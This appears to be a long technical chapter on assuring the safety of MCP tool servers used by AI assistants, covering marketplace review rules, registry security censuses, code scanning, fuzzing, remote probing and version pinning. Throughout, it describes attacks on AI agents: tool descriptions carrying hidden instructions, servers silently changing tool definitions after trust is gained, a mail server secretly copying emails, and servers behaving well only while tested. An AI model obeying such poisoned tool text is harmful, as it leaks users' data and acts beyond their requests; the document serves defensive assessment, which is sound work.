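Anthropic's rules address tool poisoning. Anthropic says reviewers reject descriptions that contain hidden instructions, tell Claude to call software the user did not request, or send it elsewhere for instructions on how to behave. Anthropic also prohibits servers from collecting more of a conversation than they need. These rules apply to every listed server, but most get only the automatic scan. Anthropic chooses which servers to test more closely based partly on how useful they seem to be for Claude's users.

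The Verified label supports the claim that each tool worked and met the policy when Anthropic tested it. Anthropic says that verification is not a security audit and that the developer can change the tools after review. Another version of the page, Anthropic's *Connector verification*, describes Verified servers as reviewed "for quality and security", which sounds much stronger. Anyone who cites the label in an assurance argument should keep a dated copy of the definition.

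OpenAI does more after approval. It stores each tool's definition, including its description and input format, and periodically compares this with what the server now offers. If a publisher changes a tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition until the new one passes automated checks. Publishers must submit a new plugin to move a server to another hostname. These rules would make it harder to repeat the Deadbugz attack, in which a server changed its tool descriptions after the third call.

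OpenAI's checks would not stop a repeat of the postmark-mcp attack. OpenAI keeps the tool definitions but no copy of the server's code, and a change to the code takes effect as soon as the publisher deploys it. The attack added a line to the code without changing the definitions, so comparing definitions would not have detected it. OpenAI's approval is evidence about who published the server and what text the model reads, but it does not support the assumption in the email assistant's assurance argument.

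GitHub runs a directory too, and the official registry relies on it, among others, for closer moderation. The evidence that GitHub reviews entries comes from a test by OX Security, which submitted a malicious trial entry to eleven registries in the spring of 2026. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that nine accepted it. According to the company, only GitHub's registry blocked the entry, which leaves one of the eleven unexplained. The test is a good reason to doubt that a listing elsewhere implies a review. It is weaker evidence about GitHub's own review, because blocking one entry doesn't show what GitHub checks for or how often it would catch another.

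### Counting weaknesses in the official registry

Marketplace rules describe what reviewers look for, but not what the listed servers are like. Kraishan's census, the fullest attempt to find out, covers all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026, with 72,606 records of their versions. Kraishan could fetch source code for 14,353 of the servers and scanned it for 31 patterns, grouped into eight kinds of weakness. The scanner flagged 2,183 of these servers (15.2%), including 1,599 (11.1%) with at least one weakness that Kraishan classed as high severity.

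A scanner of this kind matches text but does not analyze what the program does with it. Kraishan therefore checked a sample by hand, which few studies of MCP have done. The 414-item sample contained 42 flagged findings for each of seven weaknesses and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The eighth weakness, tool poisoning, had no findings to check. Of the 294 flagged findings, 165 (56%) were genuine.

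Kraishan then corrected the figure for each weakness:

corrected share = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × (genuine findings ÷ findings checked)

For servers open to the network without a login, this gives 1,373 ÷ 14,353 × 30 ÷ 42, or 6.83%. The correction has very different effects on different weaknesses:

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Genuine in the hand check | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
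| Open to the network without a login (high severity) | 9.57% | 30 of 42 | 6.83% |
| Dependencies not fixed to a version | 2.96% | 39 of 42 | 2.75% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 30 of 42 | 0.95% |
| Running commands built from unsafe input (high severity) | 1.06% | 7 of 42 | 0.18% |
| Permissions broader than necessary | 0.88% | 10 of 42 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 16 of 42 | 0.26% |
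| Passing a caller's credential to another service (high severity) | 0.68% | 33 of 42 | 0.54% |

The corrected high-severity figures total about 7.6% of scanned servers. Most of this comes from careless default settings, such as a server that accepts connections from any computer able to reach it. These are easy to check in a local server's settings, so a deployer could reasonably look for them first.

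The 7.6% is best read as a minimum. Kraishan found real, high-severity problems in 2 of the 120 files that the scanner had passed, and treats this 1.7% miss rate as small. But the average repository in the scan had about 19 files, and if each file independently had a 1.7% chance of containing a missed problem, roughly a quarter of repositories would contain at least one. Two cases are far too few to support that estimate, but they do show that an unflagged server isn't necessarily sound. One person also did all the labelling, and nobody tested whether an attacker could exploit the weaknesses.

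An author should not use 7.6% as the probability that a particular server is weak, because it excludes the third of servers without available code. Many of those may be commercial products whose publishers keep the code private.

### Popularity

Many users should find more faults in a server than a few would, but GitHub stars are a weak measure of use because a star only shows that somebody clicked a button. Attackers can also invent a community, as the fake contributors to the Oura server show.

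In the census, a server's stars had almost no relationship to its number of findings (the correlation was 0.008). When Kraishan sorted the servers into ten groups by stars, the most popular group had the lowest rate of high-severity problems, at 7.5%, but the rate did not rise steadily as popularity fell. It was highest in the second-lowest group, at 18.6%. Kraishan suggests that these servers had attracted some users but little scrutiny. This is hard to accept, because about half of all servers in the census had no stars, so the lowest few groups can hardly have differed in popularity.

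More popular servers appear less likely to have high-severity findings once size and age are held constant. In Kraishan's statistical model, the odds of such a finding are about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for an otherwise identical server with no stars. But popular servers also tend to have more code, which raises the odds. Stars, size, age, recent maintenance and licence together explained very little of the difference between servers.

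The connection method a server declared was more informative. Of the 308 servers that still declared SSE, an outdated method, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement. An outdated method suggests that nobody has maintained the server, though it doesn't cause the other weaknesses.

### How often registry entries change

Even good evidence about a server may describe an earlier version of it. Of the 8,900 servers in the census with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network address between versions. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the description or destination changed while the names and identifiers stayed the same. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days, so a reviewer would typically have had to look on the day of publication to see the original.

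These figures are less alarming than they sound. About nine in ten of the silently changed servers had an edit to their short registry summary, which is separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. Many of these edits may only have corrected a typo or mentioned a new feature.

The more serious group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most were routine moves to new hosting, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish such a move from a takeover. Many of the 8,900 servers have no remote address, so the share among remote servers must be higher than 4.2%.

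The MCP Registry's records do not include tool definitions: the tools' names, descriptions and input formats. According to the registry, nobody can alter a version's recorded details after publication, but a publisher can still rewrite the tool definitions without changing the registry entry. The census could not count how often this happens. A deployer who wants to detect such changes has to pin the definitions and compare them separately.

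Kraishan also found that servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. The comparison did not adjust for code size, and larger projects may both change more often and give the scanner more to flag. Frequent unexplained changes are still a reason to look more closely at a server, and checking for them takes little effort.

### Why estimates of tool poisoning differ

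The census detected no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers, whereas an earlier study is widely cited for finding it in 5.5% of 1,899 servers. Most of the difference comes from how the researchers measured tool poisoning, rather than from a decline in the little more than a year between the studies.

The 5.5% comes from Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*. They searched 583 code repositories for ordinary vulnerabilities and found some in 42 (7.2%). To look for tool poisoning, they used mcp-scan, a program that reads the tool descriptions of a running server. Because installing each server was laborious, they drew a random sample of 83 repositories and managed to scan 73. The 5.5% is therefore about four servers. With a sample that small, the share that mcp-scan would flag across all the repositories could plausibly be from 2% to 13%.

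The paper's summary gives the 5.5% right after the figure of 1,899 servers, and later writers have combined the two. For example, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) presents the 5.5% as a result for all 1,899. Hasan and colleagues call the four cases "potential" tool poisoning in their results, so the cases are unconfirmed scanner warnings.

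Such warnings are often wrong. AppSec Santa, a website that compares security tools, ran two scanners on 33 servers in April 2026 and reported 27 pattern-based detections, only 6 of which were genuine concerns. The rest were mostly ordinary tool descriptions. If the same proportion held for the four servers in the earlier study, about one would have been a genuine concern. The scanners and servers were different, so this only illustrates how far the 5.5% could fall.

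An innocent description can easily resemble an attack. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found 18 servers with suspicious tool text across four registries. In five of them, the developers had told the model to use another tool, apparently without realising that this could cause confusion. One email tool's description included an instruction to use a second tool to remove a message from the inbox. Whether that counts as tool poisoning depends on how the researcher has set the detector.

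Kraishan set the census scanner to ignore many harmless phrases, such as a warning not to treat some text as an instruction. This reduces false alarms but may also make the scanner miss attacks that use unusual wording. Kraishan calculates that with no detections in 14,353 servers, the true rate of obvious poisoning is unlikely to exceed 0.027%. However, the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, and the same calculation for those alone gives a limit of about 0.09%. Neither limit covers disguised instructions or text that a remote server sends but that isn't in its public code.

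The two results are therefore compatible. Blatant tool poisoning is probably rare in the official registry, and nobody has a reliable figure for the subtler kind. In an assurance argument, "a scanner found no poisoning" means only that nothing matched that scanner's patterns, so a reviewer should ask how many planted examples it catches.

Calibration matters for other weaknesses too. In *Hunt Them All*, written for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 MCP server repositories for vulnerabilities, and judged only 4.1% of those it identified to be exploitable. Studies that report raw detections can give very different figures for equally safe servers.

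### Where public servers run

OX's October 2026 review, which the previous section used for its expired domains, looked at a different property. OX sells security products, and its research lead wrote the article in The Hacker News that presents the results. The 15,465 servers came from five registries and shared 5,095 distinct hostnames, so the percentages refer to hostnames and not to servers:

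- 15.6% led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia.
- 2.3% no longer led anywhere, including six on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.
- 0.45%, or about 23, went through consumer tunnels.

These numbers measure where servers run, not how anyone reviews them, so they don't establish the article's conclusion that MCP marketplaces have "no guardrails and no review". That conclusion also doesn't fit the published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI. The six expired domains are only about one in 850 hostnames. A foreign location is not a weakness in itself, and for a French hospital a server in the United States might be the problem.

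A hostname's location is evidence of where the first machine to receive the data was on the day of the check. OX notes that an operator could start on an American address and later send the traffic elsewhere. A hospital that has promised to keep patient data in one country would also need to know where the operator stores and forwards it, which an address lookup cannot show.

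## Inspecting and testing a tool server

Evidence from publishers, registries and marketplaces does not settle whether the email server sends hidden copies. The deployer can investigate this directly by reading the server's code, scanning it, comparing it with the tool descriptions, or running the server and watching what it does. All of this is possible with a local copy. A closed remote server, whose operator keeps the code private, allows much less:

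| Method | With a local copy | With a closed remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Shows everything in the files, including behaviour that has not started yet | Impossible |
| Scanning | Finds known patterns in code and descriptions | Finds known patterns in descriptions only |
| Comparing code with descriptions | Finds missing, extra or different functions | Impossible, though the deployer can compare descriptions with replies |
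| Running the server | Shows replies, files opened, programs started and network connections | Shows replies, errors and response times |

### Reading and scanning the code

Reading a server's code can reveal behaviour that no test has triggered, such as a line that starts copying emails next month, but it is slow. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003), in *Integrity Static Analysis of COTS/SOUP*, checked an industrial control system with about 120,000 lines of code before its use in a new safety role. They ran several programs that look for dangerous constructs without executing the code. These programs produced about 100 warnings per 1,000 lines. Analysts read the code and cut these to about 10, of which experts on the system accepted about one as a genuine problem, usually a minor one. The work took about three person-days per 1,000 lines. At those rates, checking an email server of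 2,000 lines would take about six person-days and yield about 200 warnings, of which about two would be genuine. The rates will differ for a modern server in another language, but somebody will still have to sort the warnings.

Every tool that Bishop and colleagues used missed some faults of the kinds it was built to find. Their analysis produced more than half of the safety programme's findings but none of the major ones, most of which had been found in use. Engineers had corrected those before the analysis began, so it could not have found them. Still, many of the faults found in use were timing problems or mismatches between software and hardware, which are hard to see in code alone.

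Language models read code much faster than people, but they also raise many false alarms. For Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser searched for vulnerabilities using an agent based on Google's Gemini, which flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities. A second agent with the same model removed obvious mistakes and kept just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random 2,287 of the flagged vulnerabilities to an agent based on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept only 438 for people to review. The agents had different instructions, so these results don't allow a fair comparison of the models. But a deployer who stops after the first pass will probably have a list of mostly false alarms.

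Ready-made scanners have the same problem. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected more than 64,000 servers and made over 37,000 of them runnable. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, which is no help in choosing between them. Fewer than half of the alerts in a hand-checked sample were true, and the scanners often contradicted each other. Accuracy also depends on the type of weakness, with the share of genuine findings in Kraishan's census ranging from 17% to 93%.

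A scanner that reads only the advertised list of tools has even less information. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's MCP scanner on servers that researchers had tampered with. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the 1,140 sessions in which none did, so its warnings were almost useless for telling the two apart. Detectors that had records of what the programs did on the computer caught over 92% of the attacks with at most 5% false alarms, although the researchers set the detection thresholds on the same sessions. A deployer who uses a closed remote server has no such records from the operator's machine and has to rely on the advertised list.

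### Comparing the code with the description

An assurance argument often relies on tool descriptions being true. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often they are not. They treat a tool as a pair: the description D, which includes the name and input format, and the code C. Φ stands for what the tool is for, and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as files it changes or data it sends. A tool is inconsistent if

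Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act  or  Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

"Claim" marks what the description states or implies, and "act" marks what the code does. A tool is inconsistent if its function differs from the described one or if it has any effect the description does not mention. The hidden recipient in postmark-mcp would be such an unmentioned effect. Warning of an effect that never happens does not make a tool inconsistent.

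The definition gives two main types of mismatch:

- Mismatched functionality made up 75.2% of the cases. The description may leave out a function, claim one that doesn't exist, describe a different task or be too vague to pin down. One tool's description offered weather forecasts, but the code looked up exchange rates. Claiming too much was the most common fault, at 35.4% of all cases.
- Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%. The tool does its stated job but also uses a lot of computing resources, changes stored files or settings, or sends data elsewhere. One tool for "local" conversion of PDF files uploaded them to an outside company.

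A false claim about a safeguard is especially dangerous for an assurance argument. According to one tool's description, the user had to approve each order before the tool placed it on a trading exchange, but the code submitted orders immediately. An author who relied on that description would have wrongly claimed that a human approved each order.

A program called DCIChecker was built to find such cases. It collects the function behind each tool, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and sensitive operations such as network requests. It then asks a language model whether the description and the code agree and, separately, whether they disagree. If the answers conflict, another query decides between them. In a hand-checked sample, asking only whether they agree found 47% of the inconsistent tools. Asking only whether they disagree found all of them, but about a fifth of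 the warnings were false. A deployer who only asks a model whether some code matches its description is therefore likely to get too much reassurance.

Shi and colleagues applied DCIChecker to 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers written in Python. It flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%) as inconsistent, and 775 servers (35%) had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare. Excluding them raises the flagged share to 11.2%.

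An assistant usually has several servers, which raises the chance of a mismatch somewhere. If a deployer draws five servers independently from this population, the chance that none has an inconsistent tool is 0.65^5, or about 12%. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − 0.65^5 ≈ 88%

Deployers do not choose servers at random. The study found that 8.27% of the servers accounted for 60.3% of the cases, and that tools on the same server tended to have the same kind of mismatch, perhaps because developers reuse templates and habits. In the extreme case where five servers from one publisher are either all good or all bad, the chance that at least one is bad would be 35% instead of 88%. The assistant might also never call the inconsistent tool. Most mismatches would be more likely to cause a failed task than a leak, since undeclared side effects were the main problem in only about 2.5% of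 all tools.

The reported accuracy of DCIChecker also needs an adjustment. To measure it, the researchers took 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and labelled them by hand. Eight of the flagged tools were in fact consistent, and five of the passed tools were inconsistent. The program had thus caught 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, which is the reported recall (the share of real cases found) of 97.5%. But half of that sample consisted of flagged tools, whereas in the whole collection the program passed almost eight tools for each one it flagged. Its misses therefore count for too little. Applying the same error rates to the whole collection gives:

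- Inconsistent tools among the 1,907 flagged: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- Inconsistent tools among the 15,123 passed: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
- Recall: 1,831 ÷ (1,831 + 378) ≈ 83%

The program probably missed about one inconsistent tool in six. This estimate is based on only five errors, so allowing for chance, the recall could be from about 68% to 94%. The corrected total is about 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those with a description.

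A pass is still useful evidence, since only about one in 40 tools that passed was inconsistent. But DCIChecker follows calls only within a project, so it could miss a hidden copy made by an outside library.

### Running a local copy

For the email assistant, the most direct test is to run the server against a stand-in for the mail provider, a small program that records each request and delivers nothing. The tester then compares the recipients in each request with those in the agent's tool call. The malicious version of postmark-mcp would have failed this test on the first message.

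That test works because the tester knows what to look for. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) derives tests from the tool descriptions. It is a fuzzer, a program that feeds a tool large numbers of generated inputs, including hostile ones. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes, but a tool can disclose a private file without crashing. ToFu therefore uses a language model to match each input to a library of 74 security checks, which then determine whether something has gone wrong.

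One of the tools took a webpage's address and returned a screenshot. Its code accepted anything formatted as a URL. Because the tool's description mentioned a webpage, the model selected checks that required the tool to refuse addresses of files on the server's own disk. ToFu then requested the file that lists the computer's user accounts, and the tool returned a screenshot of it and reported success.

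The researchers ran ToFu on 273 servers with 3,405 tools and found 508 candidate vulnerabilities. After reproducing them by hand, they rejected 103 as harmless and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253 on 118 servers. More than two-thirds were of two fairly mild kinds. In 115 cases the tool returned dangerous text from its input without neutralising it, which does harm only if another program then mishandles the text, and in 58 a caller could forge lines in a log. The more serious vulnerabilities included 64 in which a tool or group of tools could reach files outside the intended folder, seven in which a tool or group of tools could be made to contact forbidden network addresses, five that leaked data and three that let a caller run commands.

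The 118 servers are 43% of those tested, but this is not an estimate for servers in general. The researchers started from 13,875 records and kept only Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars. They then dropped any server that they could not build or on which every call failed, often because it needed a login.

Even for the servers that ran, a clean result would have been weak evidence:

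- Each tool normally got one minute of testing. Longer runs on 34 servers revealed another 22 vulnerabilities, which took between 111 seconds and 70 minutes to appear.
- Three identical runs produced 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three.
- Claude Sonnet 5, asked to review each tool, flagged 119 servers, one more than ToFu. Only 71 servers were on both lists.

A test can also find no vulnerabilities because the tool never performed its task. On one server for managing websites, ToFu called all 123 tools, but only one succeeded because the others failed at login. A report of no vulnerabilities in 123 tools would have been accurate but almost useless as evidence of safety. A deployer can avoid this by giving the server a test account and counting only calls that reach the code that performs the tool's task.

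Another technique is to plant recognisable values in files, settings and inputs, then look for them in what the server returns to the model. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes using this technique on 33 servers that had already gone through a shallow run. More thorough calls showed planted data reaching the model in 60 cases, on 12 of the servers. Some of these cases may be legitimate, since a tool for reading files should return their contents, so a person has to judge each one.

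These tests should run on an isolated machine without real passwords or customer data. During Ananto and colleagues' tests, one server deleted files outside its folder, another closed terminal sessions it had not opened, and a third started new processes without limit.

### Testing a remote server from outside

A deployer can find vulnerabilities in a closed remote server by sending inputs and studying the replies. Padilla's audit of July 2026 covered 414 servers on the public internet and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report to the servers' maintainers. Its testing program had 34 modules, of which 13 examined descriptions and other published details and 21 sent probes.

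Without the code, a tester has to infer faults from the size, content or timing of replies. On a server for searching documents, Padilla sent an input that would make a database condition true for every record. The reply was much larger than normal, which is good evidence that the server had passed the input to its database unchecked. On another server, Padilla asked a tool to fetch an internal address where cloud computers keep login credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with a baseline of 0.3 seconds. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the address, but a connection that timed out would also cause a delay. The server probably tried to reach the address, but the delay is weaker evidence that it could have got the credentials.

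Padilla checked all 68 vulnerabilities by hand but worked alone and did not measure how often the program raises false alarms or misses real faults. The program's automatic counts are therefore less reliable than the 68. It found signs of tool poisoning on 47 servers, but nobody knows how many are genuine. Padilla also left out 226 confirmed servers because they refused the probes, sent malformed replies or had gone offline. For ethical reasons, the audit did not test whether anyone could overload a server.

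External testing can also reveal faults in large companies' servers. *MCPGuard* (2026) tested 32 public servers from companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft for errors already found in a software kit used to build such servers. All 32 accepted two kinds of malformed value when a connection opened. Another probe, which was possible on 21 of the servers, requested data under an invalid identifier. Fifteen servers rejected the identifier, five looked for the data anyway and one accepted the request. A deployer can use such probes to learn something about a remote server's dependencies, which would otherwise be left blank in the inventory. But the probes only test how a server handles malformed messages, so a server could pass them all and still misuse a customer's data.

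The deployer can test a remote email server by sending messages to its own mailboxes and confirming that they arrive. If the server sends through the deployer's account with a mail provider, the provider's log may show any recipient the server added. Neither check would reveal whether the operator stores the text or passes it on by another route. The deployer should get the operator's permission before sending hostile inputs, since other customers may be using the same machine.

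### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a tester sends 300 emails through the stand-in mail provider and finds no extra recipient. Let p be the chance that any one call goes wrong. If the calls are independent, the chance that n calls all go right is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). The tester wants to know how large p could be before a clean run becomes unlikely, and the usual threshold for "unlikely" is 5%. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, this happens when pn = 3. With 95% confidence, then,

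p ≤ 3/n

For 300 clean calls, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean run of 300 would happen at most 5% of the time. The probability that the server is sound also depends on what the deployer knew about it beforehand, so it is not the same as the 95% confidence level.

A limit of 1% is weak for a claim about confidentiality. A company that sends 1,000 emails a day could not rule out ten leaks a day. To support a limit of one in 10,000, the tester would need 30,000 clean calls. With a stand-in provider this may take only a few hours, but the calls must also resemble the company's real email. If the tester never sends an attachment, the result does not apply to emails with attachments.

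The 3/n limit also holds only if the test detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. A tester can estimate the share it detects by planting faults in copies of the server and counting how many the test catches. Even if the test catches all 20 planted faults, by the same reasoning it might miss up to about 14% of faults.

### Servers that behave well only while tested

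The 3/n limit assumes that every call is equally likely to fail, but a publisher who wants to deceive can choose when the server misbehaves.

A malicious server can pass testing by recognising the test. Testers often use invented names, short messages and addresses ending in example.com, which a server could detect. A server that copies only emails containing the word "invoice" would pass every test without that word, whether testers sent 300 calls or 30,000. An honest server would pass them all too, so the tests could not distinguish the two.

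A server can also wait before misbehaving. Deadbugz waited for three calls, and another server might wait for 1,000 calls or until a set date. Padilla's program compared a server's tool list with a second copy taken 30 seconds later or after a single call, so it might have missed even Deadbugz. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) describes a benchmark built around servers that behave honestly while they gain trust and then act against the agent.

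Test results also stop applying if the publisher replaces the code. Even perfect results for every harmless version of postmark-mcp would have set no limit on the failure rate of the malicious one. The operator of a remote server can make such a change between the last test and the first real email. Long use without trouble can support a stronger claim than a few hundred tests, but only for the version that was used.

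Testers can make this kind of deception harder by copying the wording and recipients of real emails with the personal details altered, leaving the server running for weeks, and moving the computer's clock forward. With a local copy, they can also search the code for counters, dates and conditions that depend on the recipient, and write tests that trigger them. Each step rules out particular tricks, but the 3/n limit still doesn't hold, because nobody can list every condition that a publisher might have chosen.

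### Wording an inspection finding

"We tested the email server and found it secure" tells a reviewer almost nothing. A useful finding identifies the version, the date, the method, the method's error rate and whatever the inspectors did not examine. For a local email server it might read:

On 3 December 2026, two engineers ran version 2.3.1 of the email server on an isolated machine, after confirming that its package hash matched the inventory. They made 300 calls modelled on November's email and compared the recipients in each outgoing request with those in the call. They found no extra recipients. If failures are independent and equally likely on every call, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. In a separate trial, the test caught all 20 hidden recipients that a colleague had planted, but with only 20 cases, it could still miss up to about 14% of similar faults. The results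 apply only to version 2.3.1, and the engineers did not read the code of the server's libraries, test attachments or look for behaviour that starts after a delay.

A reviewer can use the hash to check whether the company still runs the same package, and the list of omissions to find defeaters for the author to address. The condition attached to the 1% figure matters most, because without it a reader could assume the figure holds even if the publisher is dishonest.

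If the inspectors used a scanner, they should report its name, version and settings, and its error rate on servers like this one. For example, if they report that DCIChecker found no mismatch, they should add that it is estimated to miss about one in six inconsistent tools. If nobody has measured the error rate, they should say so.

For a closed remote server, an honest finding is shorter:

On 3 December 2026, between 10:00 and 12:00, two engineers made 300 calls to the email server at the address in the inventory. All 300 messages reached the intended test mailboxes. The operator does not disclose which version was running. The engineers could not examine the code or see whether the server stored the messages or sent copies elsewhere.

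This supports the claim that the server delivered those messages. The assumption that it sends them to nobody else is still untested.

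## Keeping the evidence tied to the version that runs

The finding about the local email server applies to version 2.3.1 as it ran on 3 December 2026. If an automatic update installs version 2.3.2 the next day, the 300 clean test calls are evidence about a program that the company no longer uses. Evidence can also weaken while the server stays the same, for example when a researcher publishes a flaw in one of its libraries. Whoever writes an assurance argument therefore has to know whether the tested version is still running and whether anything learned since the test weakens the evidence.

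### Expiry dates and hashes

Giving every review an expiry date is a simple precaution, but dates alone miss most changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 snapshots of the official registry taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026. About 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days. Three-quarters of the servers never changed, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes. New servers changed most often, so a recently listed server needs checking sooner than an old one.

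The same servers kept changing, so extrapolating from the daily rate of change overestimates how fast evidence expires. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If every entry had the same independent chance of changing each day, 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30, or about 36%, would change in a month. The real share was a third of that.

Bharti also checked 18,543 verdicts from an automatic scanner that judged servers by their registry descriptions. Of these, 747 referred to text that was no longer published. Only 13 of them had passed their expiry date, so relying on dates would have missed the other 734. Comparing a hash of the judged text with a hash of the published text would have exposed all 747. About half were out of date from the start because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry. A reviewer should therefore take the hash from the running server during the inspection.

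The scanner was Bharti's own. The registry description is a summary of at most 100 characters, not the text the model reads. Nobody has measured how quickly live tool definitions change, so no source supports a particular interval between reviews. An expiry date is still a useful backstop, because unchanged code keeps the same hash even after someone discovers a flaw in it.

### What each kind of pin leaves free

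Pinning a component means specifying its exact version and refusing or flagging any other. Without a pin, an installation takes the current version. The software company Red Hat (2026) warns that a user who reinstalls an unpinned plugin for a coding agent gets whatever is on the project's default branch at that moment.

A version label may not be exact enough. In git, the system that most programmers use to store code, a project's owner can move a tag such as "v4" to a different commit. *Tags move, so lock what your build pipeline runs* (Heaton, 2026) describes an attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a popular component for building software on GitHub. In March 2025 an attacker moved all its version tags to a malicious commit, and projects that had changed nothing began printing their passwords and keys in their build logs. A commit identifier or a package hash is safer because it depends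 on the content.

Even an exact pin covers only the thing it names:

| What the deployer fixes | How | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Package version | Record the commit, or the version and its hash | The libraries that the package depends on |
| Dependencies | Install from a lock file, which lists every library with its version and hash | Settings, the operating system and any outside service that the server calls |
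| Tool definition | Keep a hash of the name, description and input format | All of the server's code, and what it does with the inputs |
| Remote endpoint | Record the hostname and refuse any other | The program running there, the company that controls it and where it sends data next |

A local server can have the first three pins, but a remote server can have only the last two. Pinning the definition of `send_email` would not have protected against postmark-mcp's late change, because that change was in the code.

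The host also has to check that it received what it asked for. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reports that four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested plugins by their pinned commit but never verified what arrived. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report a clean installation at the pinned commit. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed this. As of 21 September 2026, Microsoft had not, and Google did not intend to because it was retiring Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the account by the company that found the flaw, points out that no marketplace can fix it because the missing check belongs in the agent. A deployer can guard against such errors by hashing the installed files and comparing the result with the hash in the inventory.

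### Corelight's test of a pinned server

Corelight's test, published in November 2026, shows how much can change while a version number stays the same. James Lagermann, a director at Corelight, studied a workstation in the company's lab where AI coding assistants used tool servers to manage other systems. In one week these servers made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so a malicious library would have had valuable access.

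Zorz reports that one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although its configuration named a single fixed release and nobody edited it. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library that handles login tokens and the MCP software kit.

The cause was uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. One community project supplied a lock file, but the launcher used the package's looser list of requirements instead, so it chose about 60 packages afresh each time it rebuilt the server's environment. An assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored build, but the store contained 19 builds of the same release and commit, about one for every two days.

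Corelight found the same weakness in other servers. It reviewed 35 from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and for 23 of them the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every start, or at every installation or build. The sample wasn't random, so the proportion can't be generalised to all servers, but the review shows that dependencies may still change when users follow the publisher's instructions.

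Lagermann's team then froze five servers by fixing each one to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, starting it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and each one's list of installed packages always matched its list from installation day. The first test ran longer, for five weeks, but at the pace seen then, several new builds would have appeared in two weeks. The team compared package lists and not behaviour, so the result shows that freezing keeps the same code in place, but not whether that code is good.

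### Freezing or updating

Frozen code gets old, and it may already be old when it is frozen. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages, including some that mattered for security, were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. An old package isn't necessarily vulnerable, but if it has a known flaw, the frozen server keeps that flaw until somebody updates the package.

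Automatic updates deliver fixes sooner, and attacks too. A hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours before somebody removes it. Suppose one is available for three hours, and a launcher rebuilds a server every 48 hours at a time unrelated to the attack. The chance that a given machine fetches the bad release is 3/48, or about 6%. For a company with 20 such machines that rebuild independently, the chance that at least one fetches it is

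1 − (45/48)^20 ≈ 72%

A frozen server would fetch nothing during those three hours. It would be exposed only if somebody happened to be updating it.

Freezing versions is the better default for an assurance argument, because automatic updates may replace the code that the evidence describes. Frozen servers still need a routine for finding and fixing flaws. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning, keeping a record of the changes. This is practical because a lock file lists the exact packages to check.

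Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, pins servers in its MCP catalogue to specific commits and reviews every proposed move to a new commit through a pull request. Two AI coding agents examine the changes and label the risks, and a person makes the final decision. Docker treats the reviewing agents as untrusted too, because the code they read could manipulate them. The process records who accepted which changes, and an author can cite that record in an assurance argument if the deployer installs exactly the commit that Docker reviewed.

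### How reliability grows with use

Every update also discards some of the evidence that comes from long use. The worst-case formula for the mean time to failure (MTTF) from Bishop and colleagues shows how much:

MTTF(t) ≥ (e × t) / (N × d)

As before, t is the total time in use across all users, N is the number of faults at release, and d is the average number of failures a fault causes before someone fixes it.

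A short derivation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a fault causes failures at a constant rate λ, and each failure leads to a fix with probability 1/d. The chance that the fault is still present after time t is e^(−λt/d), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

λ × e^(−λt/d)

A fault that causes frequent failures has probably been fixed by then, and one that causes very rare failures adds little to the failure rate. A fault adds the most in between, at λ = d/t, where it adds d/(e × t). N faults therefore add at most N × d/(e × t), and dividing 1 by this rate gives the formula.

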